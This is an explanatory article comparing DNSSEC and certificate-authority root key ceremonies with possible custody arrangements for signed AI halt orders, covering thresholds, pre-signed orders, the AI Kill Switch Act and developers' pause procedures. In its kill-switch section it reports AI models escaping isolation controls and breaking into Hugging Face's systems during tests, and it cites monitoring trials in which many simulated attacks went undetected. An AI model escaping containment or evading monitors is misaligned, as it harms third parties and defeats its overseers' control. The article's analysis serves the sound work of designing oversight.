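# Root key signing ceremonies as a model for the custody of AI stop keys

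## What is a root key ceremony, and what would an AI stop key be?

A root key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded meeting at which several people together create, use, copy or destroy a cryptographic key on which many other keys depend. The best-known ceremonies are held for the root of the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names into network addresses, and for certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the keys of websites. Anyone who could forge a root key's signatures could impersonate many of the systems that depend on it, so the people in charge of these keys have accepted slow, laborious meetings to make forgery hard.

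An AI stop key would be a private key used to sign halt orders that AI systems, or the machines that run them, would accept. Its holder could stop a great deal of computing with one message, which is a reason to guard it as closely as a root key. But a stop key might also have to work within minutes, and root key ceremonies were not designed to be fast.

### Keys, signatures and the chain of trust

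Digital signatures use pairs of keys. The private key is a secret number, and the public key is a matching number, or pair of numbers, that the owner can give to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both that message and that key pair.

Small numbers can show how RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message is the number 5. (Real systems first use a hash function to turn a message of any length into a number of fixed length.) The signer raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The checker raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the message. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and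 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which nobody has a practical way to factor on present-day computers.

A valid signature shows that someone who could use the private key signed this exact message, but not that the signer was right, honest, or acting freely.

Now suppose that a company runs a data centre and wants its machines to act on halt orders from its safety desk and from nobody else. The company creates a root key and copies the public half onto every machine. That stored copy is the trust anchor, which the machine accepts without further proof. The safety desk creates a key pair of its own, the working key. The company then uses the root key to sign a short statement: this public key may sign halt orders until 31 December. Such a signed statement is a certificate. One night the desk signs the message "halt run 41" and sends it out together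 with the certificate. Each machine that receives it goes through three checks:

1. Does the signature on the certificate fit the trust anchor?
2. Is the certificate still in date, and has nobody revoked it?
3. Does the signature on the order fit the public key that the certificate names?

If all three succeed, the machine halts run 41. It doesn't need to have the safety desk's key in advance, because it can verify that key using the root key's signature. This is a chain of trust with two links.

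Because the root key signed the working key months earlier, it can stay in a safe when a halt order is sent. If a thief steals the working key, the company can revoke it and sign another without changing the trust anchors. A thief with the root key could appoint his own safety desk, and the company would have to replace the trust anchor on every machine by a route that does not rely on the stolen key. A halt order also needs a date or serial number. Otherwise, anyone who had recorded last month's order could send it again, and its signature would still be valid.

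### What guards the root key

A root key is usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with the private key without releasing it. An HSM makes the key very hard to copy, but it signs whatever an authorised user submits. The main risk is therefore misuse by the people who can switch the device on.

A threshold deals with those people. Under an m-of-n rule, any m of n keyholders together can use the key, and fewer cannot. One way to build this is to set up the HSM so that it signs only after m people have inserted their smart cards. Another is to divide a secret into shares. Take a straight line on a graph, let the height at which it crosses the vertical axis be the secret, and give each of three people one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the secret. One person alone has a single point, through which lines of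 every slope pass, and so learns nothing useful. (Real systems do the same with whole numbers and remainders, and with curves when the threshold is higher than two.)

At the root of the Domain Name System, three of seven outside volunteers are needed to switch on the HSM. Under such a rule, three dishonest keyholders can misuse the key, and five who are absent or refuse can make it unusable. In general, if a key requires m of its n keyholders, m people can misuse it and n − m + 1 can block it. Raising m while n stays the same makes misuse harder and blocking easier.

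A threshold keeps any single person from using the key, but three keyholders could still meet in private, sign the expected document and then sign a second one, and outsiders would have no way to find out. In a ceremony, a script fixes each step beforehand, and witnesses and cameras record whether the participants follow it. This gives people who were not in the room evidence that the key was generated inside the device, that nobody made an extra copy and that the device signed only what the script listed.

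### Three powers inside a "kill switch"

Lawmakers and journalists who want a way to halt an AI usually call it a kill switch. The term combines three powers, each of which belongs to a different key. The stop key is used to order a halt, a restart key to lift it with a signature, and the root key to name who may do either, by certifying the other two keys. The restart key may have different holders from the stop key and a higher threshold.

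Halting an AI system and lifting the halt are best kept separate, since halting is urgent and lifting the halt rarely is. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, during internal tests in July 2026, the company's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, the company responded with a single decision, immediately pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet through tools. Lifting the pause took weeks of separate decisions, as OpenAI went through the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A significant number were still on hold when the post appeared.

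A California proposal would make the same distinction in law. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the proposal, which comes from a state report of 16 November 2026, using coverage from the Anadolu news agency. State officials could halt a model if they had strong evidence that a catastrophe was close or that people might well lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the state would rescind it when the imminent danger had passed. Developers could also ask a court for a temporary injunction, which would give judges some of the power to lift a halt. The proposal is not binding until the legislature acts.

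Proposals differ on who could order a halt. California's report would give the power to state officials. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A rival bill would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security. Courts can resolve such overlaps over months, but a machine that checks signatures cannot weigh competing statutes and will act on any stop key certified under its trust anchor. Whoever controls the root key therefore decides in practice whose orders the machine follows.

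A halt can take more than one form. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) notes that the state's report describes a multi-layered system of intervention. The software firm MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026. The switch blocks the credentials that the agent needs, so the halt does not depend on the agent's cooperation. A signed stop order would likewise have to state what it stops, and sending it to the infrastructure would be safer than sending it to the AI system itself.

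### Wrongful stops and missed stops

Custody of a stop key has to prevent two failures, wrongful stops and missed stops. A wrongful stop is a halt ordered without good authority, as when a thief uses the key, an insider exceeds their remit, or someone replays an old order. A missed stop is a justified halt that does not come in time, perhaps because a keyholder is asleep, a smart card is missing, or too many keyholders refuse. For a fixed number of keyholders, raising the threshold m makes wrongful stops less likely but missed stops more likely.

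Adam Thierer, a critic of government shutdown powers at the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a power immediately against a cyber intrusion, and that misuse or unforeseen trouble was far more likely. He gives no cases to support this prediction. He also doesn't distinguish unauthorized use from bad decisions by the rightful holders. Good custody can keep an impostor from giving the order, and a threshold can keep one official from giving it alone. But if the rightful holders together make a foolish decision, the signature will still be valid, and the remedy has to come from whoever can lift the halt.

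Many failures to stop an AI would also occur because nobody had noticed the attack, and no arrangement of keyholders can prevent those. Axios reports that in trials of Anthropic's automated monitoring, half of 40 simulated attacks were never detected across ten runs, and only 8 were detected every time.

### Where the demand for minutes comes from

The short deadlines come from AI developers' procedures, of which OpenAI's is the most specific. In its August post, OpenAI describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text the model produces) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring finding something worrying. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot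 conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The pause would therefore come about an hour after the first flag, if everyone meets the targets.

Under OpenAI's rule, the teams stop a running job when they are unsure. The rule covers reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations with tools for models at or above a set level of capability, as well as all tool use by Astra, the model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities. Stopping when in doubt is sensible for a training run, because a mistaken pause wastes time and money but the staff can restart the run. The choice would be harder for a system that hospitals or banks depended on, but the rule does not cover such systems.

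The evidence that minutes matter is limited. The 30-minute figures are a target and an expectation, and there is no published record yet of how often the teams meet them. There is also little history to go on, since OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The July incident is weaker support for haste than it first appears, because OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, as Axios reports. If that estimate is right, a procedure that took several hours would have been fast enough in that case. But the estimate is the company's own, made after the fact, and a later attack could easily move faster.

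According to Axios, OpenAI is working towards an even quicker method, "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If software triggered the halts, no keyholder could approve each one. People would have to decide beforehand which halts the software may trigger, and someone would need the power to override it afterwards.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is the most detailed legal text on stop orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The clauses discussed here come from the print published by Lieu's office, dated 13 July. Its coverage tests, reporting deadline and fines match those of the introduced bill as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes them. When that article appeared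 on 26 November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January.

The bill applies to systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the system to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary of homeland security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (the running of a finished model), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to an earlier version, and whether a measure could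 disrupt critical infrastructure.

The secretary can order a halt, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Under the text of the bill, the secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. This trigger is narrower than the one in the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which says the power reaches any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Ten deaths or $100 million in damage would qualify as a covered incident if the system's unintended conduct caused them. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuit of a goal that neither developer nor operator intended would also qualify, even before any damage. All of these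 count only outside structured testing, so, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it is unclear whether the bill would reach an incident like July's.

The bill sets no limit in minutes or hours for the halt, so the secretary would presumably have to write one into the order. The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to three duties that follow an order, not directly to the halt. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry, notify operators and users, and confirm to the secretary that it has carried out the order. The last duty implies that the halt should also be prompt. The consultation with two other senior officials takes time as well.

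The bill has few provisions for lifting a halt. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to decide, after which an undecided petition counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for ending one, whereas California's proposal ties the end of the halt to the end of the danger. Fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

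The bill has no rule on how a company should verify that an order comes from the secretary, and it does not mention signatures, keys or keyholders. This is partly understandable, because the bill's "switch" is a legal order that a company's staff carry out, and they can telephone the department to check it. But the penalties encourage staff to comply before checking, which would help an impostor with a convincing forgery. The definition of a covered incident also depends on authentication, since interference counts only when the instruction to shut down was lawful, and somebody has to be able to tell whether it was. The secretary could address authentication in the 90-day rules, or in the voluntary shutdown standards due within 180 days.

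The companies' public accounts do not fill this gap either. OpenAI names the teams that its monitoring system alerts, but its August post does not explain how the machines recognise a genuine pause order, whether anyone signs it, or who may sign the order to resume. Axios's survey of the emergency brakes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce describes no signing procedure at any of them. The companies may well have such procedures and keep them private for security. From these accounts, though, an outsider cannot tell whether one stolen staff login would be enough to halt or restart a frontier training run.

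## How does the DNSSEC root key ceremony work?

The root key of the Domain Name System (DNS) is part of DNSSEC, the security extensions that add signatures to the DNS. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through an affiliate that operates as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Unlike the AI developers, the key's keepers publish their rules, ceremony scripts and video of the key in use.

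### What the key signs

When someone types example.org into a browser, a machine known as a resolver looks up the address. Without signatures, the resolver has no reliable way to tell a forged answer from a real one. With DNSSEC it can check a chain of them. It stores the public half of the root's key signing key, the KSK, as its trust anchor, and works downwards from there:

1. The KSK's signature covers the root's key set, a short list of public keys that includes the zone signing key, or ZSK.
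2. The ZSK's signature covers the root zone's entry for .org, which contains a hash of .org's own key.
3. The .org registry's signature covers a hash of example.org's key, and example.org's signature covers the address.

CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the key signing key (KSK) is used so rarely because it signs only key sets. Its operator needs it only when the keys change, whereas the zone signing key (ZSK) is needed whenever any other data in the zone changes.

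Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, operates the zone signing key (ZSK). Under ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), Verisign signs the root zone daily in a partly automated process and moves to a new ZSK every quarter. Each new ZSK needs a signature from the key signing key (KSK), so IANA holds about four ceremonies a year.

Most zone owners run both the KSK and the ZSK themselves, but at the root, nobody who helps control access to one key may help control access to the other. A thief with the ZSK could forge entries in the root zone only while resolvers accepted a key set that listed it. Stealing the KSK would be as serious as stealing any other root key.

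### A quarter's worth of signatures

The KSK can stay in a safe between ceremonies, even though the root zone changes daily, because each ceremony produces signatures for months ahead. ICANN divides the year into four cycles, which begin on the first of January, April, July and October. IANA holds the ceremony for each cycle in the preceding quarter, at least 33 days before the cycle starts. Verisign can then run the root zone for the whole cycle without the KSK.

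IANA divides each three-month cycle into nine ten-day slots, extending the last to the end of the quarter, and signs a key set for each slot. Every signature is valid for 21 days, the longest period the rules allow, so consecutive signatures overlap by 11 days. This overlap gives Verisign some slack if it publishes a new set late.

In the last quarter of 2026, slot 1 runs from 1 to 10 October, slot 2 from 11 to 20 October, and so on until slot 9, which runs from 20 to 31 December. If the signature for slot 9 takes effect on the first day of the slot, it expires around 10 January. IANA signed the batch on 12 August, about 151 days earlier, which is within the 180-day limit on how far ahead a signature may expire.

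ICANN does not explain why it chose the two limits, but their effects are fairly clear. A thief who obtained a ZSK that Verisign had already retired could replay an old key set containing it, but only until the signature on that set expired. The 21-day limit keeps that period short. The 180-day limit reduces the number of signatures that exist before they are needed, and ICANN treats those signatures as confidential until Verisign publishes them.

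As an exception, the rules allow IANA to sign further ahead if there is reason to fear that later ceremonies cannot take place and executives at both organisations approve. IANA keeps the extra signatures in its own custody, at a key facility and in off-site storage, until they come within the 180 days. They work much like a pre-signed order, which someone signs in advance and holds until it is needed.

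### Seven people from four roles

People must pass three nested barriers to use the key signing key (KSK). Switching on the hardware security module (HSM), the innermost barrier, depends on outsiders.

| Barrier | Who must take part | What is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe room | One Ceremony Administrator and one Internal Witness | The two safes |
| Equipment safe | One of two Safe Security Controllers for this safe | The HSMs, the signing equipment and the encrypted backups |
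| Credential safe | One of two Safe Security Controllers for this safe | Deposit boxes that hold the officers' credentials |
| HSM | Three of seven Crypto Officers | The KSK |

Two safes count as one barrier in ICANN's scheme, and the people add up to seven from four roles.

The Ceremony Administrator runs the meeting and operates the equipment. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) requires the Internal Witness to accompany the administrator in the ceremony room and the safe room, so that the administrator is never alone with the equipment. The witness also keeps the record. ICANN's script for the seventh ceremony, in 2011, had all participants sign the witness's copy of the script at the end, with their citizenship, the date and the time. Each Safe Security Controller knows the combination of one safe, according to the 2022 version of the procedure.

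The Crypto Officers are members of the internet community who serve limited terms and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Under IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, they switch on the HSM and vouch to the community that the ceremony went properly.

Nobody may hold two of these roles at once. IANA checks each candidate's identity in person and also checks their employment, references, education and, where national law allows, credit records. It repeats the background check at least every five years. ICANN chose the combinations of people so that, by its own estimate, the chance of dishonest people forming one of them is less than one in a million.

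These roles have changed little since 2010. *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter and Lamb, 2010) listed all of them two months before the signed root went into service, and the 2024 procedure adds only a "staff witness".

### Ceremony 62, 12 August 2026

IANA's cryptographic key manager announced the ceremony on 31 March, more than four months ahead, and reserved the day after it in case something went wrong (Foley, 2026). It took place in El Segundo, California, at one of IANA's two key facilities. The objectives listed in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) were to sign the ZSK for the last quarter of 2026 and to destroy two old HSMs. IANA's standing rules set out the main steps of a ceremony, and the timestamps in the log file names show roughly when the participants reached each one.

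At least four tiers of physical security surround the signing equipment, and each tier requires two-factor authentication. The system logs and films every entry. Visitors and anyone else without specific authorisation need an escort.

**Opening the safes.** One controller opens the credential safe. Each deposit box inside has two locks, one for a guard key that the administrator brings and one for the officer's own key. The rules require three Crypto Officers to be present whenever anyone opens a box. Each officer takes out a sealed plastic bag that has a serial number and cannot be opened and resealed without visible damage. In the 2011 script, the participants read the bag numbers aloud so that everyone can compare them with the record of the previous ceremony. The other controller opens the equipment safe, which holds the HSM in its own bag.

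**Starting the equipment.** The signing computer runs an operating system that IANA publishes for anyone to download. Neither the computer nor the HSM has a network connection, so the administrator sets the clock by hand to within three minutes of a reliable source.

**Activating the HSM.** The officers' credentials go into the HSM one at a time, with a PIN for each. After the third, the device is ready to sign. At least three officers must stay while it is active. The HSM's log for ceremony 62 begins at 2:12 p.m.

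**Checking the request.** Verisign sends its signing request beforehand over an authenticated web connection, and IANA staff carry it to the signing computer on removable media. The request is a file that lists the ZSKs for each slot. It goes through three checks:

- The software checks that every ZSK in the request has signed the sets that include it, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) specifies. This proves that the sender holds the matching private keys.
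- The software also loads the response from the previous ceremony and traces a chain of trust from it to the new request.
- The participants compute a hash of the file and compare it with the hash that Verisign reports by some other route, for example aloud over the telephone.

Someone who broke into the web server could substitute a request containing his own keys, and those keys would pass the first check. The spoken hash matters because he would also have to deceive the people comparing the hashes. But the hashes would still match if intruders had corrupted the request inside Verisign before anyone computed the hash. The participants confirm that the request is the one Verisign sent, without judging whether Verisign should have sent it. The holders of a stop key, however, would often have to judge whether a halt was justified.

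The ceremony needed four signing runs, logged between 3:01 and 3:17 p.m., because IANA was replacing the KSK. According to slides at DNS-OARC, a forum for DNS operators, the new key was due to start signing on 11 October, the first day of slot 2. One run covered that plan, and the other three covered ways to postpone the change or reverse it. A Crypto Officer who attended ceremony 57 describes the same practice in *DNS Root Key Signing*, published by LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. When Verisign gets the signatures back, it checks them against the published trust anchor.

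After the signing, the participants use three credentials to switch the HSM off. IANA prefers to use different credentials from those that switched it on, which presumably shows whether they still work. The participants then put the HSM and the credentials into new numbered bags and return them to the safes. At the next ceremony in the same building, participants can check whether anyone has opened a bag since.

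Getting to the key took much longer than using it. The time between the advertised start and the first signing log was 121 minutes in August, 126 minutes in February (from the files in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60*, 2026) and 104 minutes in April (from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026). At all three ceremonies, the last signing log came 10 to 16 minutes after the first, and the computer repeated the job three or four times in that period. A faster machine would therefore save almost nothing. A stop key that has to work within minutes would need a shorter route to the signing device.

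### A PIN that everyone knows

Each Crypto Officer's smart card stays in a deposit box in the building, and the officer keeps a metal key to that box. A thief who stole the metal key could not use it outside the building, and inside would still need the guard key and access to the safe room and the safe.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a public document, sets the PIN for every card to 11223344. IANA does not explain this choice, but a public PIN removes the risk of forgotten PINs leaving the HSM unusable. Volunteers handle a card a few times a year at most, so they would tend to forget a secret PIN or write it down. With the PIN public, anyone who has an HSM and three of its cards can sign, so the protection depends on physical custody of them.

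This makes the officers' threshold weaker than it sounds. The administrator, the witness and both controllers can together reach the HSM and the deposit boxes. If they conspired, they could drill out the locks on three boxes and take three cards. With those cards and the PIN, which they already know, they could use the HSM to sign anything without any officer's consent. A threshold scheme in which each officer kept a secret share at home would stop these four people.

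The four would, however, find it hard to hide their actions. The building's systems would log and film their entry, and the officers would find drilled locks and torn bags at the next ceremony. This fits the aim stated by IANA, which calls "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the private key "completely unacceptable". Detection is very useful for a root key because the operator can replace a key that it knows to be compromised. It is less useful for a stop key, because a wrongful stop takes effect when the machines receive the order, and finding a torn bag weeks later does not undo it.

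Newer equipment may have changed some of these details. IANA now allows two makes of HSM, the older Keyper and the Thales Luna. In 2024 a subscriber to an ICANN mailing list inferred from the manufacturer's documentation that the Luna uses small electronic tokens instead of cards, and that a token can be cloned, including its PIN, on apparently any Luna device (*Thales Luna Credentials questions*). If the inference is right, someone with suitable equipment could copy a token and put it back, and an intact bag would be the main evidence that nobody had done so.

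### Copies, recovery shares and old keys

A fire could destroy a key that existed in only one HSM, so IANA keeps the KSK at two sites, El Segundo and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has spare equipment and everything it needs to sign, including its own seven Crypto Officers. Ceremonies alternate between the sites. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) gives Culpeper as the location for November 2025, and the next three ceremonies were in El Segundo, Culpeper and El Segundo.

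Any copy of the key could be stolen, so the rules cover each copy from its creation. IANA generates a new KSK inside an HSM at a planned ceremony. The private key may leave the device only in encrypted form, on two smart cards or two backup HSMs for each site. The participants seal these in signed and numbered bags before they leave the room, and staff in trusted roles take them to the other site. The July 2024 agenda in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024) included an example of the last step, importing two backup HSMs with the new KSK at El Segundo.

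The new key may not go into service until every copy is in its safe. If IANA loses track of a copy in transit, it has to treat the key as compromised and never use it. Losing the key at this stage does little harm, because no resolver relies on it yet. The makers of a stop key could adopt this rule unchanged, since they could discard a key that no machine trusts yet without having to update any machine.

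The encrypted copies are useless without the key that encrypts them. IANA splits that key into seven shares, any five of which can reconstruct it. Seven more outside volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, each keep one share in a tamper-evident bag, in places far apart. IANA needs the shares only in a disaster, for instance if both HSMs at a site fail and no other working device can supply the key.

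Five dishonest share holders could rebuild the encrypting key but would have nothing to decrypt, because the encrypted copies are in the equipment safe, and reaching them requires the administrator, the witness and a controller. Those three insiders could take a copy but not read it. Mathematics therefore protects the outsiders' part here, unlike in the case of the drilled boxes. The higher threshold also makes sense for shares kept in homes and offices without guards or cameras.

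Recovery requires five of the seven shares, so losing three prevents it, and a volunteer might not notice for years that a share had disappeared. Each holder therefore has to prove to IANA once a year that they still have their share. IANA has one recovery procedure for when two to four shares are permanently lost and another for when more than four are. It doesn't explain why it chose that threshold, but anyone who found five lost shares would have enough to rebuild the key.

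IANA must also destroy old keys, because some resolvers may go on trusting them. After replacing a KSK and keeping it for 30 days, IANA must destroy the private key at the next ceremony at each site, and it may not archive a copy. It erases the key using the HSMs' erasure function and destroys the HSMs themselves later. In 2026 it destroyed two at Culpeper in April and two at El Segundo in August, and it published certificates stating that their critical components had been destroyed. A certificate covers only the known copies of a key, so the conclusion that nobody made another rests on the whole record, beginning with the ceremony at which the key was generated.

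### What outsiders can check

The ceremonies are public. IANA has room for a few observers in person, broadcasts the event live and recommends that viewers read the draft script beforehand. For ceremony 62, it later released the proposed script, the script annotated during the ceremony, footage from three cameras, the operating system with its hash, and logs from the computer and the HSM. The files from ceremony 60 were online eight days after the event, according to another notice from Foley (2026).

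With this material, a viewer at home can compare the video with the script to see whether the participants skipped or added a step. She can note the number on a bag when it goes into the safe and check that the same bag comes out at the next ceremony. She can also download the operating system, recompute its hash and inspect the software. Another check doesn't depend on the video: she can request the root's key set from the DNS and test its signature against the trust anchor, which every resolver that uses DNSSEC does routinely.

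But even if the signature on the published key set is valid, someone could have used the KSK to sign a second set in secret. An attacker would send the forged set only to his victims, and everyone else would still see the real one. To believe that this has not happened, the viewer has to trust that nobody misused the key between ceremonies, when the evidence consists of seals, locks and access logs. Misuse of a stop key would be easier to detect, because people would notice a significant halt.

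The viewer also can't see inside the HSM. A device with a poor source of random numbers could produce a guessable key, and one with altered software could leak the key, but both would look normal on camera. IANA relies on devices that laboratories have tested against FIPS 140, a US government standard for such hardware, though IANA's rules allow a device that is still waiting for certification. Video can't prove that the volunteers are independent of one another, either.

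External witnesses in the room see the same things with fewer blind spots. When IANA generates a new KSK, it can also give them proof of the public key directly, and they can pass this on to their own communities. If someone later tried to pass off a different key as the trust anchor, people could check it against copies that IANA does not control. If a manufacturer installed the trust anchor in AI hardware at the factory, buyers would likewise need a copy from someone else.

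ICANN keeps its audit trails and the security measures around its equipment confidential unless it chooses to release them. A public accounting firm therefore examines the operation at least once a year, covering the physical environment, the handling of keys and signatures, and the accuracy of what IANA publishes about its practices. The firm must be independent of ICANN, its affiliate, Verisign and Verisign's own auditor, and its staff may not hold any of the keys. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* makes the reports public. The audit is outsiders' best evidence about the months without a broadcast. It is not wholly detached from the operator, which pays for it and whose management decides, with the auditor's advice, what to do about any fault found.

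## How do certificate authorities and software repositories let an offline root key govern keys in daily use?

IANA takes its key signing key out of the safe about four times a year, and Verisign uses its zone signing key for the daily signing in between. Certificate authorities and software repositories divide the work in much the same way, but they bring out their root keys less often and usually with fewer people watching.

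### One key in the safe, another at work

People's computers and phones store the trust anchors of certificate authorities (CAs). Each browser maker chooses which CAs' root keys to trust, and a bank's server has to present a certificate that a chain of signatures links to one of those keys.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA run by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issues these certificates automatically at all hours, so the key that signs them has to be in a machine that other machines can reach. To avoid exposing its root key this way, Let's Encrypt uses the root only to certify a few working keys, known as intermediates, which sign the websites' certificates. Aas (2015) announced the organisation's first keys in *Let's Encrypt Root and Intermediate Certificates* and explained that this arrangement keeps the root "safely offline".

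The industry's rules require the same division. They come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, and a browser maker can enforce them by no longer trusting a CA that breaks them. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, in the version that took effect in June 2026, forbids a root key from signing a website's certificate. The root key may sign its own certificate, certificates for intermediates and other CAs, and a few for internal equipment and status messages. An authorised person must give a deliberate command before it signs any certificate.

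A new root certificate must be valid for roughly 8 to 25 years, while a website's certificate can be valid for at most 200 days. That maximum falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029.

A CA can replace an intermediate without changing the trust anchors, but doing so breaks the systems of operators who have built the old intermediate into their software, a practice called pinning. Let's Encrypt discourages pinning by choosing at random among several intermediates each time it issues a certificate, according to Gable's *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (2025).

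Replacing a root takes much longer, because every browser maker has to add the new one and every user has to install the update. In the meantime, the old root can sign a certificate for the new root's key. This cross-certificate lets a browser that has only the old root accept certificates issued under the new one.

### What the rules demand of a root ceremony

When a CA generates a root key, the Baseline Requirements oblige it to do three things:

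- It must write a script and follow it.
- It must have a qualified auditor watch the whole process, or record all of it on video.
- It must obtain a report in which the auditor gives an opinion on whether the CA followed its procedure.

The same duties apply if a CA certifies an intermediate that an unrelated organisation will operate. For a CA's own intermediates, the forum only recommends the script and the witness or video.

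Staff must generate every CA key in a physically secure place, inside a certified hardware security module, and under "multiple person control and split knowledge", which means no single person holds enough to use the key. They must also keep a log. But the rules set no minimum number of people. The heading for m-of-n control of private keys has no text under it, and the only number is in the requirement for "dual control" when staff back up, store or recover a key. Two people would apparently satisfy that requirement, whereas a DNSSEC ceremony needs seven.

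Auditors work from a separate document, the WebTrust criteria, which the accounting profession publishes. Criterion 4.1 covers key generation. The CA's management asserts in writing that it followed its published policy, that the script contained suitable controls, that the staff carried out every step, and that the place, people and devices met the requirements. The auditor then examines the assertion and states whether it is fair.

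### Let's Encrypt's ceremony of September 2025

Before Let's Encrypt's most recent root ceremony, Gable (2025) described the plan in *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*, posted on 18 July 2025 to a mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. He linked to preview versions of every certificate and asked readers to look for mistakes that Let's Encrypt's own designs and checking software had missed.

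At the ceremony, held in Utah on 3 September, Let's Encrypt generated two root keys, Root YR and Root YE, which use different signature schemes and are valid for 20 years. It also generated three intermediates under each root. It then used the old roots, X1 and X2, to sign cross-certificates for the new ones, and used X1 to renew an earlier cross-certificate for X2. Let's Encrypt made the cross-certificates valid for seven years instead of the previous five, so that they would not be close to expiry at the next root ceremony, which it expects around 2030.

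The accounting firm BDO USA sent people to watch the ceremony. According to its *Report of the Independent Accountant*, they reviewed the script and checked each step against it as staff performed the ceremony. They also tested the controls over the private keys, the backup copies, and the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them. The firm signed its opinion on 30 September, 27 days after the ceremony, and found management's assertion fair "in all material respects".

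The auditor's report gives outsiders a professional's conclusion but little of the evidence for it. It doesn't include the number of people present or the threshold for using the keys. DNSSEC ceremonies take place every quarter, and viewers can compare the video of each one with its script themselves. Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA must have an auditor or a camera present when it generates a root key, but not when it later uses the key to certify or revoke an intermediate.

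The outsiders also have different powers. The Crypto Officers can stop a DNSSEC ceremony by withholding the credentials it requires. BDO's accountants hold no credentials and can at most write an unfavourable report. That would be serious for a CA, because browser makers rely on these reports and could drop it in favour of its competitors. The DNS has only one root, which is probably part of the reason its keepers accept much more publicity.

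### The script was wrong

The ceremony in Utah produced faulty certificates, and nobody acted on the fault for eight months. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that the cross-certificates lacked a field that should have limited the certified key to identifying web servers. Browser makers had required this field since 15 June 2025 through the policy of the Common CA Database (CCADB), which they run together.

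Somebody seems to have alerted Let's Encrypt to the problem. On 8 May 2026 it announced on its status page that it had "been made aware of a potential incident", but it didn't say by whom in its notice about the error.

The safeguards missed the error for different reasons. CAs must run checking software on each certificate before signing it, but this software tests conformity with the Baseline Requirements, which only recommend the missing field when a CA cross-certifies its own root. The certificates therefore conformed, and CA/Browser Forum's *2026-06-18 Minutes of the Server Certificate Working Group* (2026) confirm that they broke only the CCADB's policy. BDO's opinion covered the generation and protection of the keys, not the contents of the cross-certificates. If the previews matched the final certificates, the omission was also publicly visible for almost seven weeks before the ceremony.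 One reader, from another CA, asked about a different field, but nobody on the thread mentioned the missing one.

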